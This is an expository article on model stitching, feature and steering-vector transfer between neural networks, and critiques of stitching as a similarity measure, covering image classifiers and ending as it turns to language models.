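# Model stitching and the transfer of features and steering vectors between neural networks

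## Layers, internal states and the point where an output is chosen

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, the weights, come from training. Two networks that start from different random weights, or that two companies train on different data, end up with different weights throughout, but parts of one can sometimes work inside the other. Model stitching tests this most directly. A researcher cuts two trained networks in the middle, connects the layers before the cut in one to the layers after the cut in the other through a small map called the stitch, and measures how well the hybrid performs. Related experiments look for the same internal features in separately trained models, or translate a vector that steers one model's behaviour so that it steers another's. To know whether two systems will choose alike, one must also know whether the resemblance extends to the last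 steps, where an internal state turns into an output or an action.

### From a prompt to an action

Suppose a language model receives the text "The capital of France is". Software first cuts the text into tokens, each of them a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A lookup table turns every token into a list of numbers, hundreds of them in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The model then updates these lists layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running list at each position the residual stream. A layer takes in the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back:

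$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the state entering layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ is what that layer adds to it, computed from this position and earlier ones. A network's activations at a layer are the numbers it holds there for a given input.

At the first layer, the state above the word "is" encodes little more than the word itself. After the last layer it has to contain whatever the model needs to produce "Paris". The readout, which in language models goes by the name of unembedding, holds one fixed vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. Apart from a rescaling step just before it, the readout takes a dot product with the final state, $z_t = u_t \cdot h_L$, and the result is that token's logit. A formula called the softmax turns logits into probabilities:

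$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

A token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is therefore about twenty times as probable. In the loop described in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the system uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats. If the token is drawn at random, two copies of the same model can write different words from identical logits. A fair comparison of models' choices has to compare the probabilities or control the random draw.

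An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out what the model writes, so its action is usually a sequence of tokens. To check the weather, it writes the name of a weather tool and a city in a fixed format. A few tokens in the tool's name often determine which of two actions the agent takes.

Where a model settles on its output is partly a question of depth. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that early layers promote frequent tokens as statistical guesses, which later layers revise heavily using the context. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) tracked which words each internal state of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was disposed to produce when the model was asked to count to five and introspect deeply. Words like "thoughts" and "consciousness" ranked near the top until the last few layers, where the next word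 of the count displaced them. The late layers therefore seem to do a different job from the middle ones, so a finding about the middle layers may not apply to the late ones.

### The same function in different coordinates

Two networks can compute exactly the same function with different numbers in their internal states. For example, network A might have two units in its internal state, $h = (h_1, h_2)$, and two possible outputs. Its readout uses $h_1$ as the score for "yes" and $h_2$ as the score for "no". Network B stores the same information differently, with $5 - h_2$ in its first unit and $h_1$ in its second. B's readout uses the second unit as the score for "yes" and 5 minus the first unit as the score for "no", so its scores are the same as A's.

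| Input | State in A | State in B | "Yes" score in both | "No" score in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | (3, 1) | (4, 3) | 3 | 1 |
| Two | (0, 2) | (3, 0) | 0 | 2 |

A and B give the same outputs for the same inputs, but a unit-by-unit comparison of their states would find little in common. Their states are related by an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and then adds a fixed vector. Here the matrix is a quarter turn and the vector is (5, 0). The same construction works for any invertible matrix $M$ and any vector $c$. If A's state is $h$ and B's is $h' = Mh + c$, B produces the same scores as A when its readout replaces A's matrix $W$ with $WM^{-1}$ and adds the constant $-WM^{-1}c$.

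The coordinates matter as soon as someone intervenes. Adding (0, 3) to A's state on the first input gives (3, 4), and the output flips from "yes" to "no". Adding the same numbers to B's state gives (4, 6), with scores of 6 for "yes" and 1 for "no", so the push goes the wrong way. The vector has to go through the quarter turn first, which makes it (−3, 0). B's state then becomes (1, 3), and its scores are 3 and 4, as in A. (The fixed vector $c$ plays no part here, because a push is a difference between two states.)

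Real language models have this freedom too. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, along with all the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore no particular reason for two trained models to use the same coordinates. It is less obvious how much freedom a comparison should allow. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) sets out the options. Reordering the units or rotating the whole space preserves distances and angles between states, while a general affine map can distort both. A very permissive comparison can make everything look equivalent, because a linear map can usually carry any set of states onto any other when a network has more units than the experiment has inputs. The standard precaution is to fit the map on some inputs and test it on others.

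### Features, probes and steering vectors

A feature is a property of the input or upcoming output that a model represents, usually as a direction in its activations. Documented examples include the Golden Gate Bridge and desperation.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few features in a large dictionary. For a sentence about fog in San Francisco, it might use a few dozen of many thousands of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The method assumes that the underlying representation is sparse, an assumption that *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes as more realistic than the alternatives.

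A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether a model would call a tool, before the model had written any of its visible reasoning. By contrast, *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model's decision whether to intervene and found that activations before the reasoning began revealed little about the decision beyond what the input text did. With reasoning switched off, a probe at the same position predicted the decision almost perfectly, scoring 0.997 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.621 from the text alone. The point of choice therefore has a position in the text as well as a depth in the network, and both can change with how the model is run.

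Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations to shift its behaviour in a chosen way. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made steering vectors by averaging the model's state over two or three requests for each tool and subtracting one tool's average from another's. Adding this difference at the last token of a new request switched the call to the intended tool in 56–78% of pairs across eight models. Random vectors of the same length switched at most three pairs out of 210.

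Wu and colleagues' follow-up helps locate where the model chooses a tool. At the last layer, a steering vector might work merely by raising the logit of the tool's name, so they built a second vector from the readout weights for the tool names and compared the two at each layer. Near the end of the network, the name vector worked at least as well as the original steering vector. In the middle layers of the three models they examined closely, the original vector switched more tool calls, so part of the choice is made before the readout.

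### Five tests of sameness

The claim that two models are "the same inside" can mean several things, and the evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another. Five tests, in order of how much they ask, keep the meanings apart:

1. Reading: probes can read the same property off both models' activations.
2. Prediction: an affine map can predict one model's state from the other's, on new inputs.
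3. Steering: a vector that steers one model shifts the other's behaviour in the same way after translation.
4. Replacement: a translated state from one model can take the place of the other's own state, and the back part still does its work. This is what stitching tests.
5. Choice: in the same situation, both models make the same choice.

Passing the reading test is weak evidence about prediction, because a probe picks out one property from a state of thousands of numbers and the rest can differ completely. Reading the property may not even reveal much about the model. Wu and colleagues found that a separate text encoder, given only the request, identified the right tool about as well as a probe on the model's own state did. Some base models (models without instruction training) wrote the call poorly even though the right tool was represented in their state. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity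 Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that moving a state along the direction of an action probe changed whether the model used a tool, but the probe evidence for the model's internal judgement that it needed one was only correlational.

A map between models can predict a state well and still fail at steering. In a state with two independent units, the first might account for 99% of the variance while the back part of the network uses only the second. A map that reproduced only the first unit would score 99% on prediction but carry over nothing that affects the output. Successful steering therefore adds evidence that prediction accuracy doesn't provide. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) took the "elephant minus dog" vector from Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained only on text, and moved it into the image-processing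 part of Qwen3-VL-2B using a rotation fitted on other words. Shown a photo of a dog, the second model then answered "elephant". Wu and colleagues tried to transfer their tool vectors between model families and failed, so success seems to depend on the vector and the method.

Steering is less demanding than replacement because it only shifts the receiving model's existing state. A coarse shift can be enough. On a set of real software tools, the vectors of Wu and colleagues moved most calls to the right domain, such as finance, but only about a third to the right tool within that domain. A replacement state must also supply all the detail that the later layers use.

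Two networks can choose different outputs even when translated states from one can perfectly replace the other's. For example, if network B's readouts for "yes" and "no" are swapped, its internal states still match network A's exactly, up to the affine map, and a translated state from A works as well in B's back part as B's own state. Yet B now gives the opposite answer to A's every time. This is an extreme case, but milder differences only require two back parts that weigh the same information differently.

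The converse doesn't hold either. Klabunde and colleagues note that different representations can produce similar outputs, and that agreement may simply reflect easy inputs. If two agents both pick the obviously better of two tools, they pass the choice test on that input, but the result shows almost nothing about how they would handle a close call.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of the current interest in these questions goes back to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes that neural networks with different training objectives, data and modalities (such as text and images) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave. Images and sentences are shadows of one world, and a good enough model of any of these shadows should recover that world. One argument for the hypothesis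 is that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, so broader training narrows the range of representations a network can use.

Huh and colleagues' main evidence comes from comparing nearest neighbours in vision and language models. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures, they listed the ten pictures that a vision model places closest to it and the ten captions that a language model places closest to its caption. They found that the two lists overlap more as language models get better at predicting text.

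Researchers dispute how far this goes. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement with a much larger pool of candidates. For one standard pair of models, the overlap fell from 0.135, or a bit more than one neighbour in ten, with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small pool, the nearest neighbours in both models are only roughly similar items. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, had found that correcting for network size removes most of the evidence for global convergence but leaves the agreement among neighbours. Koepke and colleagues reply that those neighbourhoods were still coarse.

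The objection is strongest for pairs of models that handle different modalities. Pairs that both handle text, or both handle images, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger pools. But even among language models, *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found robust clustering of topically related concepts in three of four models and of true synonyms in only one. The paper attributes this pattern more to shared training text than to a deeper common abstraction.

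The work above concerns how models arrange their inputs. Murphy and Brostow instead compared the internal directions that most promote each of 1,456 words as output, across 23 language models. Between model families, the similarity measured by CKA (a score from 0 to 1 for how alike two arrangements are) rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in the late layers. Comparing the readout vectors alone gave 0.64. These results are the best evidence so far that convergence extends to how internal states affect outputs. However, the comparison averages over many contexts, and the same direction can promote "yes" in two models that output it in different contexts.

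### Why it matters whether two systems choose alike

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, imagines that each player can take $1,000, and that each receives a million if the other declines the thousand. If the other player is a replica who chooses as you do with probability $p$, declining has an expected value of $1{,}000{,}000p$ and taking has $1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000(1-p)$, so declining has the higher expected value when $p$ exceeds 0.5005. Evidential decision theory, which treats your own choice as evidence about the replica's, recommends declining. Lewis took the causal view and rejected that conclusion however alike the players are, because your choice doesn't cause the other's. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*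 (Oesterheld et al., 2022) shows that similarity can support cooperation without settling that dispute. In its example, each player submits a program that cooperates if a noisy measure of the difference between the two programs falls below a threshold. Cooperating gives the other player 3 points and defecting gives oneself 1. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. A player who lowers theirs to 0.9 defects 20% of the time and gains 0.2 points on average, but loses 0.3 because the programs now differ and the other one defects 10% of the time. The measure works because it tracks how the two programs make this decision, so two programs with the same picture of the world but different thresholds would not count as similar.

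Some language models cooperate more when told that their opponent is similar to them. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their opponent was, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, while GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that represented random noise, so a model's willingness to cooperate with a supposed twin is no evidence that the two decide in the same way.

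## Stitching image networks: method, results and misleading successes

Researchers developed model stitching on image classifiers, which can be trained by the dozen with modest compute and are easy to score by accuracy, the share of pictures they label correctly. Early experiments joined separately trained networks with almost no loss of accuracy. Later experiments had the same success with colour patches and random noise, so it is much less clear what a successful stitch is evidence of.

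### The procedure

Suppose networks A and B both sort pictures into ten classes. To find out whether B's later layers can work from A's internal states, a researcher does the following:

1. Freeze both networks, so that none of their weights can change.
2. Join the front part of A to the back part of B through a stitch.
3. Train the stitch, and nothing else, on a set of pictures.
4. Measure the joined network on new pictures and compare it with B.

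If $A_{\le \ell}$ is A's front part, $B_{>\ell}$ is B's back part and $s$ is the stitch, the joined network computes $B_{>\ell}(s(A_{\le \ell}(x)))$ for a picture $x$. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as the loss of the best such network minus the loss of B on its own:

$$\text{penalty} = \min_{s}\ \mathcal{L}\big(B_{>\ell}\circ s\circ A_{\le \ell}\big) - \mathcal{L}(B)$$

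The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is usually the error rate. If B mislabels 5% of test pictures and the joined network mislabels 8%, the penalty is 3 percentage points. A penalty of zero or less means that A's front part serves B's back part at least as well as B's own front part does. (The paper has "non-negative" at this point, which must be a slip, because its own examples of superior front parts have negative penalties.)

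Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, in which the state at a layer is a grid of positions, each holding a list of numbers called channels. The usual stitch applies the same affine map at every position. If both layers have 64 channels, the map has 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 adjustable numbers, while ResNet-18, a standard small image network, has roughly 11 million weights.

The stitch has to be weak, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself and hide any difference between A and B. Bansal and colleagues checked for this by using a network with random weights as the front part. The penalty was high, especially at late cuts, so the stitch could not learn the task alone. When they retrained all the layers after the cut instead of a small stitch, the test no longer distinguished a trained front part from a random one. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*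 (2025) suggests using the same random-network control to quantify unwanted learning.

There are two main ways to train a stitch. Task loss matching adjusts it until the joined network gives the right label $y$, as measured by the cross-entropy (CE), the standard training loss for classifiers. Direct matching ignores the labels and brings the translated state as close as possible to the state that B would have had for the same picture:

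$$\text{task loss: } \min_s\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}\big(B_{>\ell}(s(A_{\le \ell}(x))),\, y\big)\big] \qquad \text{direct: } \min_s\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\| s(A_{\le \ell}(x)) - B_{\le \ell}(x)\big\|$$

For an affine stitch, direct matching is essentially a least-squares problem that a computer can solve in one step. Task loss matching needs gradual training, often starting from the direct solution. Much of the later dispute concerns the difference between these two methods.

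### Early results

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the method. Their back part came from AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers and three further layers that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. The front parts came from three other networks. One had also learned from ImageNet, one from Places (a collection of scenes such as kitchens and beaches) and one from a mixture of the two. Lenc and Vedaldi trained each stitch on the task loss, with ImageNet pictures. AlexNet alone has an error rate of 43%, and the joined networks did as follows:

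| Cut at | Front part from ImageNet | Front part from Places | Front part from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Layer 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| Layer 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| Layer 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| Layer 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Without a stitch, the error was above 99%, so the networks' raw coordinates had nothing useful in common. With a stitch, the first two layers were close to interchangeable, whatever the front part had been trained on. Cutting at deeper layers raised the error, especially for the network trained on scenes. Lenc and Vedaldi interpret this as a shift from generic image codes in the early layers to task-specific ones later. Even the worst stitched combination had an error far below the 99.9% expected by chance.

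Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, stitched together pairs of networks with the same architecture and training data, which differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training pictures. They report relative accuracy, which is the joined network's accuracy divided by B's. On ResNet-20, a small network trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10 pictures, task loss matching gave close to perfect relative accuracy at most cuts, and reached 80% even at the worst one, straight after the first layer. Direct matching did well at some layers, but its accuracy collapsed at others.

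They also stitched two larger networks that label 40 yes-or-no attributes of celebrity faces. At all nine cuts, relative accuracy was between 99.8% and 100.1%. When the front part came from an ImageNet network instead, relative accuracy fell from 99.8% at the first cut to 97.0% at the last. These percentages overstate how well the stitches work, because always guessing the more common answer for each attribute already scores 87.6%. The ImageNet stitch at the last cut kept about three-quarters of B's advantage over guessing.

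Bansal and colleagues' results favour the view that all successful networks are alike, as Tolstoy says of happy families in *Anna Karenina*, over the opposite extreme, that each is a snowflake with internals unlike any other's. They trained two copies each of several CIFAR-10 networks, including a 164-layer ResNet and a vision transformer (which cuts a picture into patches and treats them much as a language model treats tokens). They could stitch each pair at every layer with a penalty of at most about 3 points. On ImageNet, they took the front parts of networks that had learned from unlabelled pictures, with labels used only for a final linear classifier, and stitched them to a network trained on labels from end to end. The penalty was at most about 5 points at any layer.

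A front part trained on 25,000 pictures also raised the accuracy of a back part trained on 10,000, and front parts from wider networks did the same for narrower ones. This is surprising because a network trained on more data could have learned features that the weaker network's later layers couldn't use.

Bansal and colleagues found that the penalty stayed close to zero at every depth for networks trained in the same way. It was high at late cuts when the front part was untrained or had learned from poor labels, which either separated only animals from objects or were partly or wholly random. The first half of the layers in a network trained on poor labels still worked as well as the standard ones, except when all the labels were random, but the later layers did not. This makes sense because a network that only has to recognise animals does not need to keep cats apart from dogs in its last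 layers, and an affine map cannot restore a distinction that has been lost. Later work has credited them with finding that late stitches fail, which overstates their result.

### Stitching without training a stitch

If two networks differ only in their coordinates, it should be possible to describe their states in a way that doesn't depend on coordinates, and then no stitch is necessary. Moschella (2024), in *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, and Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, describe such a method, which they published together in 2023 under the name of relative representations. It starts with a set of shared examples called anchors, $a_1, \dots, a_n$, which go through both networks. Each new input is then described by the angles between its state and the anchors' states:

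$$r(x) = \big(\cos(h(x), h(a_1)),\ \dots,\ \cos(h(x), h(a_n))\big)$$

For example, suppose network A's state for a picture is (3, 4) and its states for two anchors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosines are 0.6 and 0.8. Network B has the same arrangement rotated by a quarter turn and doubled in size, so its state for the picture is (−8, 6) and its states for the anchors are (0, 2) and (−2, 0). The cosines are again 0.6 and 0.8. A back part trained on these lists of cosines can therefore take input from either network with no further training. Both theses test this "zero-shot" stitching on image classification, image reconstruction and text classification.

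The method assumes that the networks differ only by rotation and scaling. If B's states were also all shifted by (10, 0), the cosines in the example would be about 0.50 and 0.32 and would no longer match. Centring the states fixes a shift, but an affine map can also stretch some directions more than others, which changes the angles. Both theses therefore combine several kinds of distance, each unaffected by different changes of coordinates. Both also fit a map from one network's states to the other's using the anchors, which amounts to direct matching on a small set of examples. All versions need some correspondence between the two sets of data, such as the same pictures, or pictures and their captions.

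No stitch is trained on the labels here, so it is harder to attribute success to something the stitch learned. But success still doesn't prove that two networks respond to the same things in a picture. If both group the anchors by class, a new picture will be at a small angle to the anchors of its own class in both networks, even if one recognises the class by shape and the other by colour.

### Why late stitches succeed so easily

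Consider a cut just before B's last layer, a linear readout that computes the class scores $z = Wh + c$ from the final state $h$. The stitch supplies $h = Ma + b$, where $a$ is A's state at the same depth. Substituting one into the other gives

$$z = (WM)\,a + (Wb + c)$$

This is a linear classifier on A's state. With ten classes, $W$ has ten rows, and as long as these rows are linearly independent, some choice of $M$ and $b$ turns the expression into any given linear classifier, including A's own readout. A late stitch between two networks trained on the same labels can therefore always match A's accuracy, and the smallest possible penalty is no greater than A's error rate minus B's. The stitch would work just as well if B's readout were a matrix of random numbers, so the test is only a probe of A.

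A few layers earlier the algebra no longer applies exactly, but something similar happens. The late layers of a classifier tend to gather the states for each class into a cluster. An affine map can almost always send ten cluster centres in a 512-dimensional space to any ten chosen locations. The stitch therefore only has to move each of A's clusters, such as "cat", to the location of B's cluster for the same class, regardless of what caused the pictures to cluster.

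Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested how far this goes. They began with pictures of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, one colour per digit, so either shape or colour was enough to give the answer. They trained one network on digits with random backgrounds, so it had to rely on shape. They trained another on pictures in which the colour determined the label and the digit was random. They then stitched the front part of the colour network to the back part of the shape network, using the pictures in which shape and colour agreed. At every cut, the stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone. By the usual standard, the two networks would count as equivalent.

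The colour network's states might still have contained traces of shape, which the stitch picked out. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues removed the digits from the colour images. A front part trained on plain patches of colour, joined to a back part trained on grey digits, classified the patches with 100% accuracy at every cut. The back part's own network scored 99.0% on its digits. Stitching also worked without a front network, when they drew ten random vectors, one per class, made 6,000 noisy copies of each and fed these to the stitch as if they were internal states.

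The larger experiments used ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, with six possible cuts. The "Stylized" network in the table was trained on ImageNet pictures whose local texture had been made uninformative, so the network had to rely on shape. The bird-song network identifies ten species from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. Its stitch had to map photographs from ten ImageNet classes to the ten bird labels.

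| Front part → back part | Cut 1 | Cut 2 | Cut 3 | Cut 4 | Cut 5 | Cut 6 (before readout) | Back part's own network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.4% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.6% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 30.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet → bird song | 15.4% | 19.0% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Random clusters → ImageNet | 4.8% | 4.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |

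In every row, accuracy is far higher at the last cut than at the first. This is the reverse of the pattern that Lenc and Vedaldi found, and it is what one would expect if late stitches only have to match up clusters. When Smith and colleagues added more noise to the random clusters so that they began to overlap, accuracy dropped, which supports this explanation. They also cut a single digit classifier and stitched it back together with every label moved up by one, so that a picture of a 0 had to be classified as a 1. This worked too, especially at the later cuts, even though the network's states for 0 and 1 must differ for it to tell them apart.

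Generative networks gave a similar result. Smith and colleagues took an encoder (a network that compresses pictures) trained on clothing and stitched it to a decoder trained to draw digits. Given a picture of a garment, the stitched network drew something like a digit.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that some of these experiments depart from normal practice, because they train and test the stitch on a task that the back part never learned. The random clusters also contain some relevant information, since they carry the class labels by construction. But the first experiment with shape and colour followed the standard procedure, and it is enough to show that a stitch can work without shared cues. A successful stitch does show that A's states separate the classes in a way that an affine map and B's remaining layers can use. It doesn't show whether B alone would have made the same choices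 as A, since B's back part produces the joined network's outputs.

The objection is weaker at early cuts. Random clusters scored below 5% at the first two cuts of the ImageNet network, where two real networks trained in the same way can be joined with little loss of accuracy. Smith and colleagues trained each stitch for only 20 epochs (passes through the data) with no tuning, and they think longer training might have made some of the early cuts work. Bansal and colleagues also found that even an untrained front part has a low penalty at early cuts, so success there is weak evidence. The most informative cuts are therefore in the middle, after random weights stop working and before clusters are enough. On easy tasks there may be no such region, since the plain colour patches worked at every cut.

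Smith and colleagues also dispute that a negative penalty identifies the better network. In their experiments, the colour network improved the shape network at every cut, and the shape network also improved the colour network at some cuts, but they can't both be the better network. Stitching a network to itself also raised its accuracy, so the stitch must do some processing.

### States that the back part never normally receives

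A second problem is that training on the task loss can favour states that B never normally reaches. Suppose B's state is normally near (1, 0) for cats and (0, 1) for dogs, and B decides by subtracting the second number from the first. A typical cat then has a margin of 1, which gives a 73% probability of "cat" and a cross-entropy loss of 0.31. A stitch that sends cats to (10, −10) produces a margin of 20 and a loss of almost zero, so task loss matching favours it, although no picture puts B in that state. Direct matching would count this as a large error, because (10, −10) is about 13 units from B's normal state for cats.

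Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, looked for this in real networks. They started from an odd result in Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues' *Model Stitching* (2022), where layers at very different depths could be joined with high accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and set two basic tests for similarity measures. Each layer should score as most similar to itself within its own network, and to the layer in the same position in another network of the same design. The table shows how often each measure picked the right layer.

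| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch, task loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitch, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Random guess | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Under task loss matching, a transformer layer usually seemed more similar to some other layer than to itself. The training must have caused this, because every stitch started from the direct solution, under which every layer is most similar to itself.

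Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish that layer's normal states from abnormal ones. In most cases the detector could completely separate the states produced by a task-trained stitch from normal ones, even though the joined network's accuracy remained excellent. This happened even for some stitches that joined a layer to itself, where leaving the state unchanged would have worked perfectly. Directly matched stitches, by contrast, gave high accuracy only when their states looked normal.

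So a back part can give the right answers from states that it would never receive in its own network, and it may not be using its usual computation to produce them. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that task loss matching is still useful as evidence against similarity, because if even this permissive method finds no working stitch, the two layers are probably not functionally similar. Smith and colleagues are more cautious about failures, since the training may have missed a good map.

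### Stricter stitches

Direct matching is the simplest remedy, and Balogh and Jelasity recommend it as a compromise between comparing geometry and comparing function. But it treats all differences between states alike, including those that B's later layers ignore. Csiszárik and colleagues found that its performance collapsed at layers where a good affine stitch existed. When they then trained such a stitch on the task loss, its fit to B's states got worse as its performance improved. In the table above, direct matching was barely better than chance at pairing the layers of two transformers. Balogh and Jelasity tested only image classifiers and leave open how general the problem is.

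Direct matching also wouldn't expose the colour network. On pictures where colour and digit always agree, the least-squares fit would send each colour cluster to the shape network's average state for that digit. These averages are normal states, and the back part would classify them correctly.

Csiszárik and colleagues tried restricting the stitch to rotations and reflections, which preserve all distances. In later layers, this was as accurate as an unrestricted least-squares fit. When they forced the state through a bottleneck of 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, a stitch trained on the task loss did better than a least-squares fit of the same size, so the directions in which states vary most are not always the ones the back part needs. With 80–90% of the stitch's entries set to zero, direct matching failed badly, but task loss matching still found a usable map.

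Restrictions like these make it harder for the stitch to contribute computation of its own, but they don't solve the clustering problem. If the class clusters within each network are about equally far apart, a rotation or reflection with some rescaling can map one network's clusters onto the other's for any assignment of labels.

In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) address the problem by changing the images used to train the stitch. They reason that two networks that rely on the same cues should also ignore the same things. For each training picture, they adjust the pixels of a random-noise image until A's front part has nearly the same state for it as for the picture. They then train the stitch on the adjusted images, with B's own response to them as the target, and test the joined network on ordinary pictures.

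If A relies only on colour, the adjusted image for a red 7 has to be red but needn't contain a 7. B relies on shape, so its response to that image is a poor target, and the resulting stitch does badly on ordinary pictures. If both networks relied on shape, B would respond to the adjusted image much as it does to the original, and the stitch would work. The target has to come from B because, with the original labels, the stitch would receive almost the same states and exactly the same answers as in normal training, so it would turn out much the same.

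Athanasiadis and colleagues report that this removes the misleading successes that Smith and colleagues had found. It also led them to revise an earlier conclusion about networks trained to withstand adversarial pictures, which someone has altered slightly to cause mistakes. These networks turned out to be less similar to ordinary ones than standard stitching had suggested. Athanasiadis and colleagues consider task loss matching too forgiving and direct matching too strict, so they add an objective between the two. It trains the stitched network to reproduce B's states at the cut and at every later layer before the output.

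This is the most convincing remedy so far, but it rests on some assumptions. The adjusted images match A's states only approximately, and the argument holds only if there is a single best stitch for ordinary pictures. B's response to an image made from noise may also be a poor guide to how it handles photographs, so a low score could exaggerate the difference between two networks. The experiments used ResNet-18 and sets of ten classes. Athanasiadis and colleagues had no independent measure of which networks are really similar, so they had to judge the method by whether its results agreed with intuition.

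### Choosing where to cut

Engineers also use stitching to make networks of intermediate size and accuracy without training them from scratch, by joining the front of a small network to the back of a large one. They need to know which cut points will work, but trying them all takes a lot of computing time. Two networks of 24 blocks each have 576 possible pairs of cut points, and Balogh and Jelasity's study, with around 40,000 stitches, took more than a year and a half of computing time on a single graphics processor.

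A quick-to-compute similarity score would be useful if it predicted which stitches succeed. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* proves that close alignment between two networks' states, measured in a way related to CKA, puts an upper limit on the error after stitching. But a stitch can also succeed without close alignment. Csiszárik and colleagues showed this by stitching a network to itself while penalising CKA during training. CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 for ordinary stitches between networks of this type, and accuracy hardly changed.

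Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, choose cut points by comparing predictions instead. They attach a linear probe to every block of each network and train it to predict the picture's class from the state at that point. For a block in one network and a block in another, they compare the two probes' class probabilities, $p$ and $q$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

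This is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. A low average over many pictures indicates a promising pair. The probes take only a quarter of a GPU-day for all 24 blocks of one network.

As a check, Sanyal and colleagues took a set of stitches between a small and a large transformer that they already knew to work well, and measured how much of it each method would have selected. Their divergence recovered 88.9%. The rule of thumb in an earlier system, SN-Net, recovered 61.1%, direct matching 33.3% and CKA only 5.5%. The networks built this way were up to 1.21 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than SN-Net's for the same amount of computation, or needed a quarter less computation for the same accuracy. (The paper cites Balogh and Jelasity as favouring task loss matching, which is the opposite of what they concluded.)

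The success of this criterion fits the clustering explanation. A probe's output depends on how well a block's state separates the classes, so a low divergence identifies blocks that separate them equally well, whichever cues they use. That is enough for building an efficient classifier, but Balogh and Jelasity warn against treating the success of such hybrids as evidence that the original networks have similar internal states.

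## Stitching language models

A language model is harder to stitch than an image classifier. It predicts a token at every position rather than one class per picture, so the stitch has to translate the state at every position. The back part then combines the translated states through attention, which lets each position use information from earlier ones. The model also scores tens of thousands of tokens instead of ten classes. Its readout matrix has far more rows than the state has numbers, so most sets of scores are impossible whatever the stitch does. A late stitch is therefore less likely to succeed for trivial reasons than one in an image classifier.

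The usual measure is the next-token loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. If the loss rises by 0.7, that probability falls on average to about half its previous value.

### Affine maps within a model family

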